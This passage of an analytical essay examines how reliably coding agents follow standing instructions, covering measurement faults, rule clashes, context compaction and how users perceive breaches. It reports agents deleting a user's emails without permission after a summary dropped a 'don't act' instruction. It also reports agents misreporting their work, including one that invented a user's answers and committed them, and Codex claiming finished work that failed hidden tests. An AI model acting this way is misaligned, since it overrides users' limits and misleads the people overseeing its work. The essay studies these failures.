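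Other faults make agents look better. 62.3% of the accepted scripts marked the rule as followed when given a commit with nothing relevant in it. The researchers left out commits that touched no relevant type of file, but a rule about database code in Python could still count as followed when an agent changed an unrelated Python file.

The scripts also checked whole files, not just the agent's changes. If an agent edited the same file five times, the scripts could therefore count five breaches for a line that somebody else wrote years earlier.

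Any of these faults could make a partly followed rule look as if agents always or never followed it. The true split is probably less extreme, but estimating by how much would require knowing how often each kind of fault occurs. The researchers also never saw what the agents would have done without the rules, so some of the 54.4% of rules that agents always followed may match what the agents do by default.

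Huang and colleagues provide separate evidence that different models tend to find the same rules hard. They measured how often each model followed each rule and compared these rates with the average of all 12 models. The correlation averaged 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. A user whose rules are hard for one model can therefore expect many of them to be hard for another.

### Two users with five rules each

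Suppose two users each have five rules that apply equally often. The agent always follows all of the first user's rules. It always follows one of the second user's rules and never follows the other four. Their adherence rates are 100% and 20%. The average is 60%, almost exactly the average in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, although neither user's rate is close to that.

These two users could each test the agent for months and still disagree. The agent either always or never follows each of their rules, so every session confirms what each user already believed. If it followed every rule 60% of the time, both would soon see it follow and break each of their rules, and they would probably start to agree.

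Contrasts like this may be fairly common. If users drew their five rules at random from the study's 2,053, about one in four would have at least four rules that agents always follow, and about one in seven would have at most one. Real files might differ even more, because the rules in one file usually come from the same author and project.

Even a user who carefully tests an agent on two of the five rules in a file and sees perfect adherence has learned little about the other three. However, agents follow some rules only part of the time, such as McMillan's comment rule, and a user with mostly rules of that kind would see both compliance and breaches.

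### When two rules clash

Measuring an adherence rate requires knowing which action would follow the rule. This was hard to determine in one case in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026). Dhuri gave four agents a 278-word instruction file and asked them to extend small web programs, each in three steps.

One line in the file required the program to demand an idempotency key for requests that a caller might send twice, such as payment calls. The key is a label that lets the program recognise a repeated request and avoid, say, charging a card twice. Another line told agents to "Implement exactly what each task asks". Some tasks involved requests that a caller might repeat but did not mention a key, so the two lines clashed, though Dhuri had not planned this.

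Codex CLI required a key in 6 of its 12 programs. Dhuri's hidden tests, written from the task descriptions, never sent a key, so requests that should have worked failed. Codex's pass rate fell from 99.0% with no instruction file to 67.7%. With a neutral file of about the same length, it passed every test. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model followed the task description, and their pass rates each changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and its own tests passed, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

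Codex has a reasonable claim to have followed the instructions, because a caller can repeat almost any request and a third line in the file told agents to resolve ambiguity by choosing "the strictest reading". But that reading must also be "consistent with the task", and the next sentence is "Do not invent scope". The examples in the line about keys also suggest a narrower rule, for payments and similar requests.

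The three other agents probably read the file better in the four programs where Codex did worst, none of which handled payments. Anyone who followed the task description to use Codex's version of those programs would have got an error. Codex's reading is easier to defend in the payments program where it failed four of eight tests, because the rule mentions payment calls. An agent that passed all eight tests there arguably broke the rule, since it must have accepted requests without a key.

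The hidden tests therefore measure agreement with Dhuri's reading of the file, as Dhuri acknowledges. Looking at the same code, a user who wanted the safeguard everywhere could report that Codex follows rules and Claude Code ignores them, while a user who wanted only what the task described would report the opposite.

Dhuri ran each combination of agent, program and file only once, and the later steps built on the first, so Codex might read the file differently another time. The user could remove most of the doubt by listing which requests need a key and saying whether the rule still applies when the task doesn't mention a key.

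## How adherence changes as a session grows longer

Leth saw Claude follow a workflow rule and then drift from it later in the same session. Anthropic names a long session as one of the conditions in which Claude "can fail to follow a prompted rule", but gives no figures. Whether longer sessions make an agent less reliable depends partly on what "longer" means, because people use the word for four different quantities:

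- tokens, the amount of text in the context at a given step
- user turns, the messages the user has sent
- actions, the commands, edits and other tool calls the agent has made
- compactions, the times the harness has replaced the conversation with a summary

A session can be long by one measure and short by another. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four sets of conversations that each averaged about 100,000 tokens but differed greatly in other respects.

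| Kind of conversation | Tokens | User turns | Turns of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with ChatGPT | 101,121 | 257 | 519 |
| Agent using tools on various tasks | 100,142 | 9 | 120 |
| Research agent | 100,481 | 1 | 311 |
| Coding agent fixing a reported problem | 104,222 | 1 | 230 |

The first two sets consist of shorter conversations joined together. A user who sends one request and goes to lunch can return to a session with as many tokens as another user accumulates over 257 messages.

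The number of compactions depends on the model as well as the work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran several models in the same harness and compacted the context whenever it reached 160,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run, Claude Opus 4.6 about five, and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Each compaction shrinks the context, so the token count can fall during a session while the other three counts only rise.

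### More opportunities, more breaches

A longer session gives the agent more opportunities to break a rule, so it will have more breaches on average even if the agent stays equally reliable throughout. If an agent runs the tests before 95% of commits, a session with 10 commits will average half a breach, and a session with 60 commits will average three. Detecting a decline requires comparing the adherence rate early in the session with the rate later on.

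A longer session gives an agent more chances to break a rule, so a score that fails the whole session for one breach can drop with length even if the agent is no more likely to break a rule at any given step. Salle and colleagues rescored their runs, giving zero to any that broke one of the task's rules. Runs without compaction then scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below. The researchers point out that runs with more compactions were also longer, so the gap doesn't show that compaction weakened adherence.

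### What happens to a rule at compaction

In most coding agents, compaction works roughly like this:

1. The context approaches a limit, typically 90% to 95% of what the model can hold. In Claude Code, the user can also start compaction early with the command `/compact`.
2. The harness asks a model to summarise the conversation so far.
3. The harness discards the conversation and puts the summary in its place.
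4. The harness reloads certain files from disk.
5. The agent carries on from the summary and the reloaded files.

According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code's summary covers the user's requests, important technical ideas and code, errors and their fixes, unfinished tasks and current work. The full output of tools and Claude's intermediate reasoning disappear. The user sees a notice that compaction has happened but doesn't see the summarising. Since November 2026 at the latest, Claude Code has also re-read the most recently modified files that Claude worked on, up to a limit of five.

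What happens to a standing rule depends on where the user keeps it.

| Where the rule is | After compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| Project's main CLAUDE.md | Reloaded from disk |
| Index of Claude's own notes | Reloaded from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule limited to certain files | Gone until Claude next reads or changes a matching file |
| Skill that Claude has used | Reloaded, but Claude Code shortens long skills and may drop the oldest |
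| Message the user typed | Kept only if the summary includes it |
| Hook | Still works, because it runs outside the context |

The testing rule therefore returns after every compaction if it is in the project's main CLAUDE.md. If the user typed it at the start of the session, it survives only when the summary includes it, and the user may never find out that it was dropped. A rule in a subfolder's file can disappear for a while and then come back, which would look as if the agent were ignoring it at random.

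Anthropic lets users set compaction to start before the model's context window is full, for example with `/autocompact 500k`, so users doing the same work can go through very different numbers of compactions. One developer might finish a day's work with none while a colleague with a smaller limit has several.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent had rapidly deleted messages from her inbox after she told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

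Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's instruction. In one session, the summary left out the restriction and also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails.

The summaries kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which suggests that losing the instruction made deletion much more likely. However, the 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points, each combined with five versions of the final message, so there may have been only 20 different summaries. If so, the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide.

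Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The mailbox and the summary were the same in both conditions, so the restatement must have made the difference. But losing the text can't be the whole explanation, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the instruction was in the newest message, where it should have had little trouble finding it. A distorted summary of the task may account for some of these deletions. The word "continue" may also account for some, and the main comparison can't rule this out because it includes no sessions in which the agent received that message without compaction.

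### How often summaries drop rules

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules into long conversations, one at a time, and compacted the conversations in several ways. On average, only 17% of the rules survived, though GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best condition and 6.7% in its worst. One simple method kept only the last five turns, so it lost almost every rule from the start of the conversation.

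Some of these losses may be reasonable, because each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, and a careful human summarising them might also drop a preference from the first conversation. But each research history was one continuous task, and the methods in one comparison kept an average of only 5.4% of the rules in these histories. In 126 cases where a rule came from a real bug report and the agent's actual work on it, no method kept more than 28.6% of the rules.

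Summaries kept rules more often when the conversation was shorter, and in the best case they kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens. They also kept rules more often when the user stated them late in the conversation, repeated them or emphasised them. With one summariser, calling a rule important and saying that it applied for the rest of the session raised the share kept from 9.1% to 24.1%. Rules about how to work were kept least often, so an instruction such as "run the tests before every commit" is likely to be lost if the user gives it only at the start of a long session.

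The most effective remedy was a second, smaller model that picked out rules from the user's messages and attached them to the summary. It preserved over 90% of the rules. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%, but the researchers measured this with two-choice questions, on which guessing would score around 50%.

Losing a rule should matter most when the agent would not follow it without being told. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested this with sessions that each contained a rule, a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request whose obvious answer would break the rule. After compaction, the breach rate for a $100 spending limit rose by 43 percentage points across seven models. Breaches increased mostly for arbitrary company rules like this one, and little for safety norms that models follow by default. A user whose rules match the agent's defaults might never notice that a summary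 had dropped them.

### Whether agents break the rules that summaries drop

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real sessions. In 44 Claude Code sessions from a public collection, they identified 269 instructions that were still in force when the session was compacted. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% when a second model did the judging. Wang and colleagues report only 17%, probably in part because they mostly tested smaller open-weight models on conversations they had assembled or altered.

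Summaries also dropped some kinds of instruction more often than others. Many of the 269 described what to build, and summaries dropped only 6.2% of those. They dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Most standing rules are of the last two kinds, so 81% is too high for them. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue the task. An agent can often recover a missing feature request from the code it has already written, but it can't learn from the code that the user wanted to approve each commit.

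They then looked at the instructions that agents later had occasion to follow or break. Agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The gap was widest for instructions about how to work, where agents broke 4 of 7 dropped ones and 3 of 19 preserved ones, but these numbers are very small.

Even if the overall gap is real, compaction explains few of the breaches in these sessions. In 26 of the 33 breaches, the summary still contained the instruction. The other seven involved dropped instructions, but at the 19% breach rate for preserved instructions, agents would have broken four or five of the 24 dropped ones anyway. Compaction would then account for only two or three breaches, so a user who blames it for a broken rule in a session like these will usually be wrong.

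Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in much longer runs on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have no source from which to restore it.

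(Part of that increase may come from which models compact most. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 of the three rules per summary and Opus 4.6 only 0.5. Since Codex also compacts far more often, it probably supplied many of the late summaries and few of the early ones.)

The timing of breaches differed sharply between models. Of the 12 runs in which Opus 4.6 broke a rule, 10 had their first breach before any compaction, typically within the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400, so compaction can't have caused those breaches. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 20 of the 21 runs with a breach had none identified before the first compaction, and in 15 the latest summary had omitted the rule that was broken. This doesn't show that the omission caused the breach, because these models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, and nearly any later breach would have followed a dropped rule.

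A more careful comparison treated each rule after each compaction as a separate case. Agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and preserved rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). This gap is in the same direction as the one in real sessions and could again be due to chance (p = 0.33). The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing a rule can cause an agent to break it, but the two comparisons by Salle and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't.

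The task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two newer models tested most thoroughly, also barely changed when compaction happened at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000. A user who looks only at the finished program could therefore reasonably report that compaction does no harm, even if a summary has dropped every rule about how the agent should work.

### Fading without compaction

An agent can become less likely to follow a rule even when the rule's text stays in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a session grows longer, but continue to follow positive requirements.

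In each trial, a model investigated a fictional server fault. At the second turn, it read a file with eight formatting rules, made up of three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a detailed report. According to the abstract, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. But the 73% and 33% come from a single rule, a ban on bullet points, in a single model, Mistral Large 3. Gamage recorded results for each rule for only four of the 12 models. The table gives the figures for the two of those four in which compliance with the ban on bullet points fell most, without any extra text in the context.

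| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 to turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 to turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% to 20% | 60% to 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% to 53% | 100% to 93% |
| No headings | 100% to 87% | 100% to 100% |
| No first person | 100% to 97% | 100% to 93% |
| No use of "however" | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
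| End with an audit tag | 100% to 100% | 47% to 33% |

Compliance with most of the prohibitions held up well, but Qwen followed one of the requirements poorly from the start. Nemotron, another of the four models, complied more with all three requirements as the session went on. Gemma, the fourth, broke almost no instructions at any session length.

A simpler explanation is that some models return to their default style. Models tend to use bullet points in long reports, so the ban works against a default, whereas few reports need the word "however". Earlier replies may add to the problem, because a reply with bullet points stays in the context as an example to copy, while a reply with the required incident number is an example of following the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of earlier replies from a weakening of the rule itself. In coding tests, Huang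 and colleagues found prohibitions no harder to follow than requirements, which is another reason to doubt the general claim.

Gamage helps to separate two measures of session length, turns and tokens. The number of turns no longer predicted failures once the analysis accounted for the number of tokens. The content of those tokens also mattered. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools made failures more common, while neutral text of similar length had a much smaller effect in one of the two models tested and none in the other. A user with many irrelevant tools connected might therefore see more failures than a colleague whose session is just as long.

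In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied a rule that becomes harder to apply as a session goes on. An agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background program toggled the lock on a random file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out whether a file was locked, because the whole history stayed in the context. Each turn was a single command, so session length here means the number of actions.

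The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule.

| Length of the episode | No written reasoning | Reasoning before each command, then discarded | Reasoning before each command and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 turns, 3 lock changes | 22.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 16 turns, 7 lock changes | 28.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn episodes, no agent broke the rule before the first lock change. After that, agents without written reasoning broke it more often as the episode continued, while the rate stayed low for agents that reasoned before each command. The longer episodes also had more lock changes, so the extra breaches may come from the number of changes to track. A rule against editing files that a colleague is working on could become harder to follow in the same way, but a rule about indentation would not.

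Discarding the old reasoning made little difference in short episodes, but in long ones it nearly tripled the breach rate, from 1.7% to 4.6%. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 also discarded earlier reasoning, so this result makes it more plausible that the bug affected adherence to rules that depended on events earlier in the session. However, the experiment used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a toy file system, so the result may not hold for larger models working on software projects.

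### Changes in manner

Users may also feel that an agent has changed during a long session because it talks differently. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of Claude Code and Codex CLI, with 12,210 user turns and 169 compactions. At various points, they copied the session so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. Another model scored how closely each reply matched an assistant's usual manner. In one example, a model given meaningless filler text denied having preferences, while the same model given a real session of the same length chose Python.

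This drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and then declined slightly rather than growing with length. Compaction didn't reset it, since the average change was only 0.03 points on a three-point scale. The size of the drift is uncertain because it depended heavily on which model did the scoring, and the averages from five judging models disagreed even on its direction.

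None of this measures adherence to standing rules. An agent that says it loves Python may still run the tests before every commit. Ding and colleagues did find that four Claude models more often ignored a request to output a single command with no introduction when it came after a real session. But that was a one-off request, and newer models often handled such requests almost perfectly. A user who notices that the agent has become chattier might think it has stopped following the standing rules, but would need to check whether it still follows them.

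### Do long sessions cause rule-breaking?

The usual complaint about long sessions amounts to this argument:

1. Users see more broken rules in long sessions than in short ones.
2. If users see more broken rules in long sessions, the agent becomes less reliable as a session goes on.
3. If the agent becomes less reliable as a session goes on, the length of the session is the cause.
4. Therefore, long sessions cause rule-breaking.

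Longer sessions almost certainly contain more breaches, if only because they give the agent more opportunities to break an instruction. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent becomes less reliable as a session goes on, since breaches can accumulate at a constant rate. Reliability does sometimes fall. In McMillan's experiment, Claude left out a required comment more often as it wrote more functions. But when Opus 4.6 broke the ProgramBench rules, it mostly did so near the start.

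One objection to the third premise is that hard tasks cause both long sessions and broken rules. A difficult bug takes more steps to fix, fills the context with failed attempts and triggers more compactions. It also gives the agent more reason to skip a slow test or force two mismatched types together. The agent might have broken the same rules on the same bug in a fresh session.

Breaking a rule can also make a session longer. For example, an agent that commits without running the tests may introduce a bug that takes another 30 turns to find. The kind of work can also change during a session, since agents usually read files first, then edit them, then commit. A rule about commits will therefore tend to be broken late in the session, even if length has no effect on the agent.

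Experiments can avoid these objections by keeping the task fixed. Gamage asked for the same report after different numbers of turns, and Mistral and Qwen still used bullet points more often in the later reports. When Wang and colleagues restated a rule to an agent, keeping its summary and mailbox the same, it deleted emails in fewer sessions. So length can cause breaches in at least two ways. It can lead to a compaction that drops a rule, and it can add text that makes some models return to their default behavior.

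It is much less clear how far this applies to the typical Claude Code user, who keeps rules in the project's main CLAUDE.md. In the studies of compaction, the rules were part of the conversation. McMillan kept the rule in CLAUDE.md and found a decline, but each session consisted of a single request. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that long sessions make some agents break some rules more often, especially rules that the user only typed into the conversation.

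### Starting afresh for each task

Anthropic advises users to clear the conversation when they switch to unrelated work. Someone who clears it before every task will rarely reach a compaction and will see far fewer sessions with a breach, even if the agent is no more reliable.

Suppose two colleagues each make 40 commits a week with an agent that follows the testing rule 95% of the time. One works in two sessions of 20 commits each, and the other starts a new session for every commit. Both can expect two breaches a week. But the first will see at least one breach in 64% of sessions, and the second in only 5%.

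A real difference appears if the two colleagues type the rule into the conversation instead of storing it in a file. Suppose compaction drops the rule halfway through each of the first colleague's long sessions, and the agent tests before only 60% of commits once the rule is gone. The first colleague can then expect nine breaches a week. The second can still expect two if they type the rule in every session, or almost five if they forget in one session out of five.

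If both move the rule to the project's main CLAUDE.md, each can again expect two breaches a week, unless the agent follows the rule less often late in a session for some other reason.

In a long session, Claude may also hand part of a task to a subagent without the user noticing. The subagent starts with its own context and none of the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, most subagents load CLAUDE.md, but the built-in ones for exploring code and planning don't. A rule the user typed earlier in the session will reach a subagent only if Claude includes it in the instructions for the subtask.

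## From what the agent does to what users report

The causes covered so far affect how an agent behaves. Before a user complains in public that it ignores instructions, several more things have to happen. For the rule about running the tests before every commit, the whole chain is:

1. Opportunity: the agent makes a commit.
2. Breach: it hasn't run the tests.
3. Noticing: the user finds out.
4. Attribution: the user blames the agent and not, for example, an unclear rule or a faulty server.
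5. Posting: the user tells other people.

Praise needs fewer steps, because someone who never notices a breach can sincerely recommend the agent.

The number of breaches a user notices is the number of opportunities for a breach, times the breach rate, times the share of breaches that the user notices. If an agent skips the tests before 10% of commits, a user with 50 commits a month who notices a fifth of the breaches will notice one. A colleague with 200 commits a month who notices four-fifths of them will notice 16, even though the agent is equally reliable for both.

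### What chance does with identical agents

Even users with equal exposure and attention will have different experiences. Suppose many people run the same agent, which follows the testing rule 90% of the time, and each person watches it make 20 commits.

| Breaches in 20 commits | Share of users |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 or more | 13% |

About one user in eight would see no failures, and slightly more would see the agent fail at least a fifth of the time. Among a million users, about 2,400 would see seven or more failures by chance alone, enough people to post many complaints online.

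Chance matters less as records get longer. After 200 commits each, about 95% of these users would measure an adherence rate between 86% and 94%. So chance is a good explanation for disagreements between people who have tried an agent for a week, but a poor one for large disagreements between people who have used it daily for a year.

Heavy users are more likely to have seen at least one breach that they can report, just as long sessions are more likely to contain one. If the agent breaches instructions at 2% of opportunities, 18% of users with 10 opportunities will see at least one breach, compared with 98% of users with 200.

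Both calculations assume that the agent is equally likely to break the rule every time. But agents always follow many rules and never follow many others, so luck hardly matters for those rules. Breaches can also cluster. In 2025, one of the faults on Anthropic's servers sent requests to the wrong machines, and the routing was "sticky", so an affected session stayed affected (Kellogg, 2025, *Anthropic full postmortem*). With such clustering, more users see no breaches and a few see many.

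### Problems that users objected to

Real sessions differ more than this kind of luck would produce. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories whose developers had published their logs. A language model searched each session for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200.

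The most common problem was that the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated, which happened in 38.33% of episodes. This figure doesn't directly measure the adherence rate, because nobody counted the constraints that agents followed. Some of the constraints, such as a request to keep a database change minimal, applied only to the task at hand.

Lost context explained only 4.30% of episodes, so forgetting may cause few of the failures that users object to. The true share could be higher, because the logs contain the conversation, which may differ from the text still in the agent's context. A rule that compaction had dropped could therefore look like one the agent had received and ignored. The model that assigned the causes also couldn't determine one for 26.85% of episodes, and in a test it matched the experts' answer on causes only 72% of the time.

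After a session with at least one problem, the next session in the same repository also had at least one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. If every session had the same independent chance of a problem, these two figures would be about equal.

These figures could arise in at least two ways. There could be a lasting difference between projects, with half having a problem in 62% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, and no connection between one session and the next. Or all projects could be alike, but a problem in one session could make a problem in the next more likely, perhaps because the same bug is still there.

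Comparing sessions that are further apart would help distinguish the two explanations. The gap between 51.9% and 33.6% is about 18 points. If researchers compared each session with the one after next, the gap should stay about the same if projects differ permanently, but shrink to about 3 points if problems only carry over from one session to the next. Tang and colleagues report figures only for adjacent sessions.

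Even a lasting difference between projects might not come from the agent. If one developer objects to every flaw and another quietly fixes the code, only the first will produce episodes, session after session. Habitually working in long sessions would also raise a project's share of sessions with a problem. The 51.9% covers problems of every kind, including faulty code and misunderstood requests. Each kind of problem was more likely than chance to be followed by another of the same kind, but the effect was strongest for badly formed commands, which have little to do with standing rules.

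### Four ways to compare the same agents

Tang and colleagues also compared agents built into code editors, such as Cursor, with command-line agents, such as Claude Code. Which group looks worse depends on the denominator used to calculate the rates.

| Measure | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems in which the agent broke a constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Problems of any kind per 100 user messages | 13.2 | 5.1 |
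| Broken constraints per 100 user messages | about 4.3 | about 2.5 |
| Broken constraints per 100 sessions | about 28 | about 34 |

(The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published figures.)

Someone who prefers editors could cite the first and last rows, and someone who prefers the command line could cite the other two. The first row is the easiest to misread, because one problem's share rises when other problems become rarer. Faulty code accounted for 22.89% of problems in editors but 8.49% on the command line, which could raise the share of broken constraints on the command line even if they were no more frequent there. The last row depends on session length, since command-line sessions typically contain more messages.

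None of these figures is an adherence rate, because none is divided by the number of opportunities to break a rule. People tend to give command-line agents larger pieces of work, so one message may create many more of those opportunities. The command-line agents' adherence rate could therefore be even better, relative to the editors', than the third row suggests. But the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison can't show that moving from an editor to the command line would improve adherence.

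Trends over time can mislead in the same way. Between February 2025 and April 2026, broken constraints made up a growing share of the problems, while the total number of problems per message fell. The number of broken constraints per message could therefore have risen or fallen, although their growing share alone might suggest that it rose.

### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much higher failure rate. Its collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026, mostly with Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% counting the times they interrupted the agent while it was working.

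Tang and colleagues found only 5.1 problems per 100 messages, even though about two-thirds of the command-line sessions they analysed came from an earlier release of this collection. Their rate is probably lower mainly because the two teams counted different things. Tang and colleagues grouped related objections into one episode and required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer wanted. Baumann and colleagues classified each message separately and also counted changes of mind. They gave their classifier "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of pushback, but a developer who says this is withdrawing a rule that the agent may have been about to follow.

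The classifier, a small language model, agreed with human labels only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The 46% is therefore a rough measure of how often users redirect an agent, and subtracting it from 100% does not give the adherence rate.

Pushback also depends on the work. It reached 74% for work on the visible parts of websites and apps, perhaps because a user can see at a glance that a button is in the wrong place. A skipped test leaves no such sign. (Pushback was equally high for debugging version-control records, but most of those prompts came from a single repository.)

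Users also differ. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by the user's behaviour. Expert nitpickers, the most common type, have a stable goal and make precise corrections. Vague requesters leave most decisions to the agent, and mind changers revise the goal partway through. If an agent adds a software library without permission, a nitpicker will probably object, while a vague requester may not care. A mind changer may be annoyed that the agent is still following an instruction given before the goal changed.

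These habits are fairly stable. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions fit that user's most common type, although some agreement is inevitable because the type is chosen from the same sessions. One person's reports may therefore be consistent for months and still reflect that person's standards more than the agent's behaviour.

How closely users check an agent's work is harder to measure than how often they push back. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% when users and agents wrote the code together. They pushed back about equally often in both groups. The agents may have done better work in the first group, or the users may have checked it less. The code written almost entirely by agents also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the jointly written code, which fits with less checking, but the kinds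 of project may have differed too.

The logging tool saves a session only when the user commits something, so the collection is missing some of the worst experiences, in which the user gives up and throws everything away. The recorded sessions had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these unrecorded sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a score of zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

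### What users notice

The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page, which displays data from these sessions, treats an agent's answer as accepted unless the user objects in the next message. But a user who doesn't object may have missed the problem, decided it wasn't worth mentioning, or fixed it by hand.

Studies of chatbots suggest that users often say nothing when a chatbot fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model review 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Many users had little chance to give one, since most conversations contained only one user message. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no such sign fell to 50%. The share is probably lower still for coding agents, because visible failures were most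 strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts.

Users can notice more failures without having a worse AI. A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), rated how skilfully people used ChatGPT. The most skilled users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Their failures were also more often visible (59%, compared with 12% for the least skilled). Multiplying these figures gives a visible failure in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and about 3% of the least skilled users'. Counting only visible failures would therefore make the most skilled users' AI look thirteen times worse.

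There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Skilled users also attempted harder tasks, which probably caused some of their extra failures. The skill ratings also came from the same conversations as the failures, and refining or questioning the AI's answers counted as a sign of skill, so users who objected to mistakes were more likely to be rated as skilled.

Critics of AI agents often give them hard tasks and pay close attention to the results. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* acknowledges that using AI for difficult, hard-to-check work, often in long autonomous runs, probably makes its faults more common and more visible. A satisfied user with small, routine tasks may have fewer faults to notice and may also look less carefully.

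### When the agent says that it followed the rule

Many users learn what an agent did from the agent's own summary. If an agent is told to run the tests before committing, but commits without running them and then reports that all tests pass, a user who relies on the summary will think it followed the instruction.

In 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported its own work. In one, a developer asked an agent to check every part of a task, and it replied that all ten items were complete. When the developer next used the feature, it crashed because a database column was missing. In more than a quarter of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken a constraint. These figures include only the cases that developers discovered.

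Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids that limitation by comparing what agents told users with the record of what they had done. It covers three kinds of overselling: claiming certainty about something the agent hadn't checked, leaving errors out of a summary, and reporting work that never happened. A judging model found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. To count as severe, a case had to involve something like blatantly misleading the user or putting untested code into live use. A false claim about one routine test run often wouldn't qualify, so these rates probably understate how often agents hide ordinary breaches.

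In one severe case, a rule required the agent to interview the user and record the answers in a file for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all 16 times. The agent invented answers, wrote them down as the user's decisions and committed the file. The user discovered this only after wondering why nobody had asked any questions.

When an agent misreports its work, two users with the same record can calculate very different adherence rates. Suppose an agent is told to run the tests before every commit. It makes 40 commits, skips the tests before six of them, and falsely claims to have run them in four of those six cases. A user who reads only the summaries will find two breaches and calculate an adherence rate of 95%. A colleague who checks the list of commands will find all six and calculate 85%. If the agent's summaries become more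 honest but its behavior is otherwise the same, the first user will think it has started to break the rule more often.

### What users blame

Users who notice a breach still have to decide what caused it, and chance makes this difficult. In the earlier example, identical agents follow the testing rule 90% of the time. Of the users whose first 20 commits are perfect, 88% will see at least one breach in the next 20, and some of them will conclude that the agent has got worse. Of the users who see four or more breaches in their first 20 commits, 87% will see three or fewer in the next 20. If they switch to an equally reliable competitor in between, they will probably credit the switch for the improvement.

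Switching models also changes other things, such as what is in the context. In *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that Claude Opus 4.8 could fix problems that GPT-5.5 couldn't. Another argued that the first user had filled GPT-5.5's context with irrelevant material and then given Opus a fresh start. They suggested giving GPT-5.5 the same fresh start, which is a sensible test. They also claimed, without evidence, that "99% of the time it is indeed the user".

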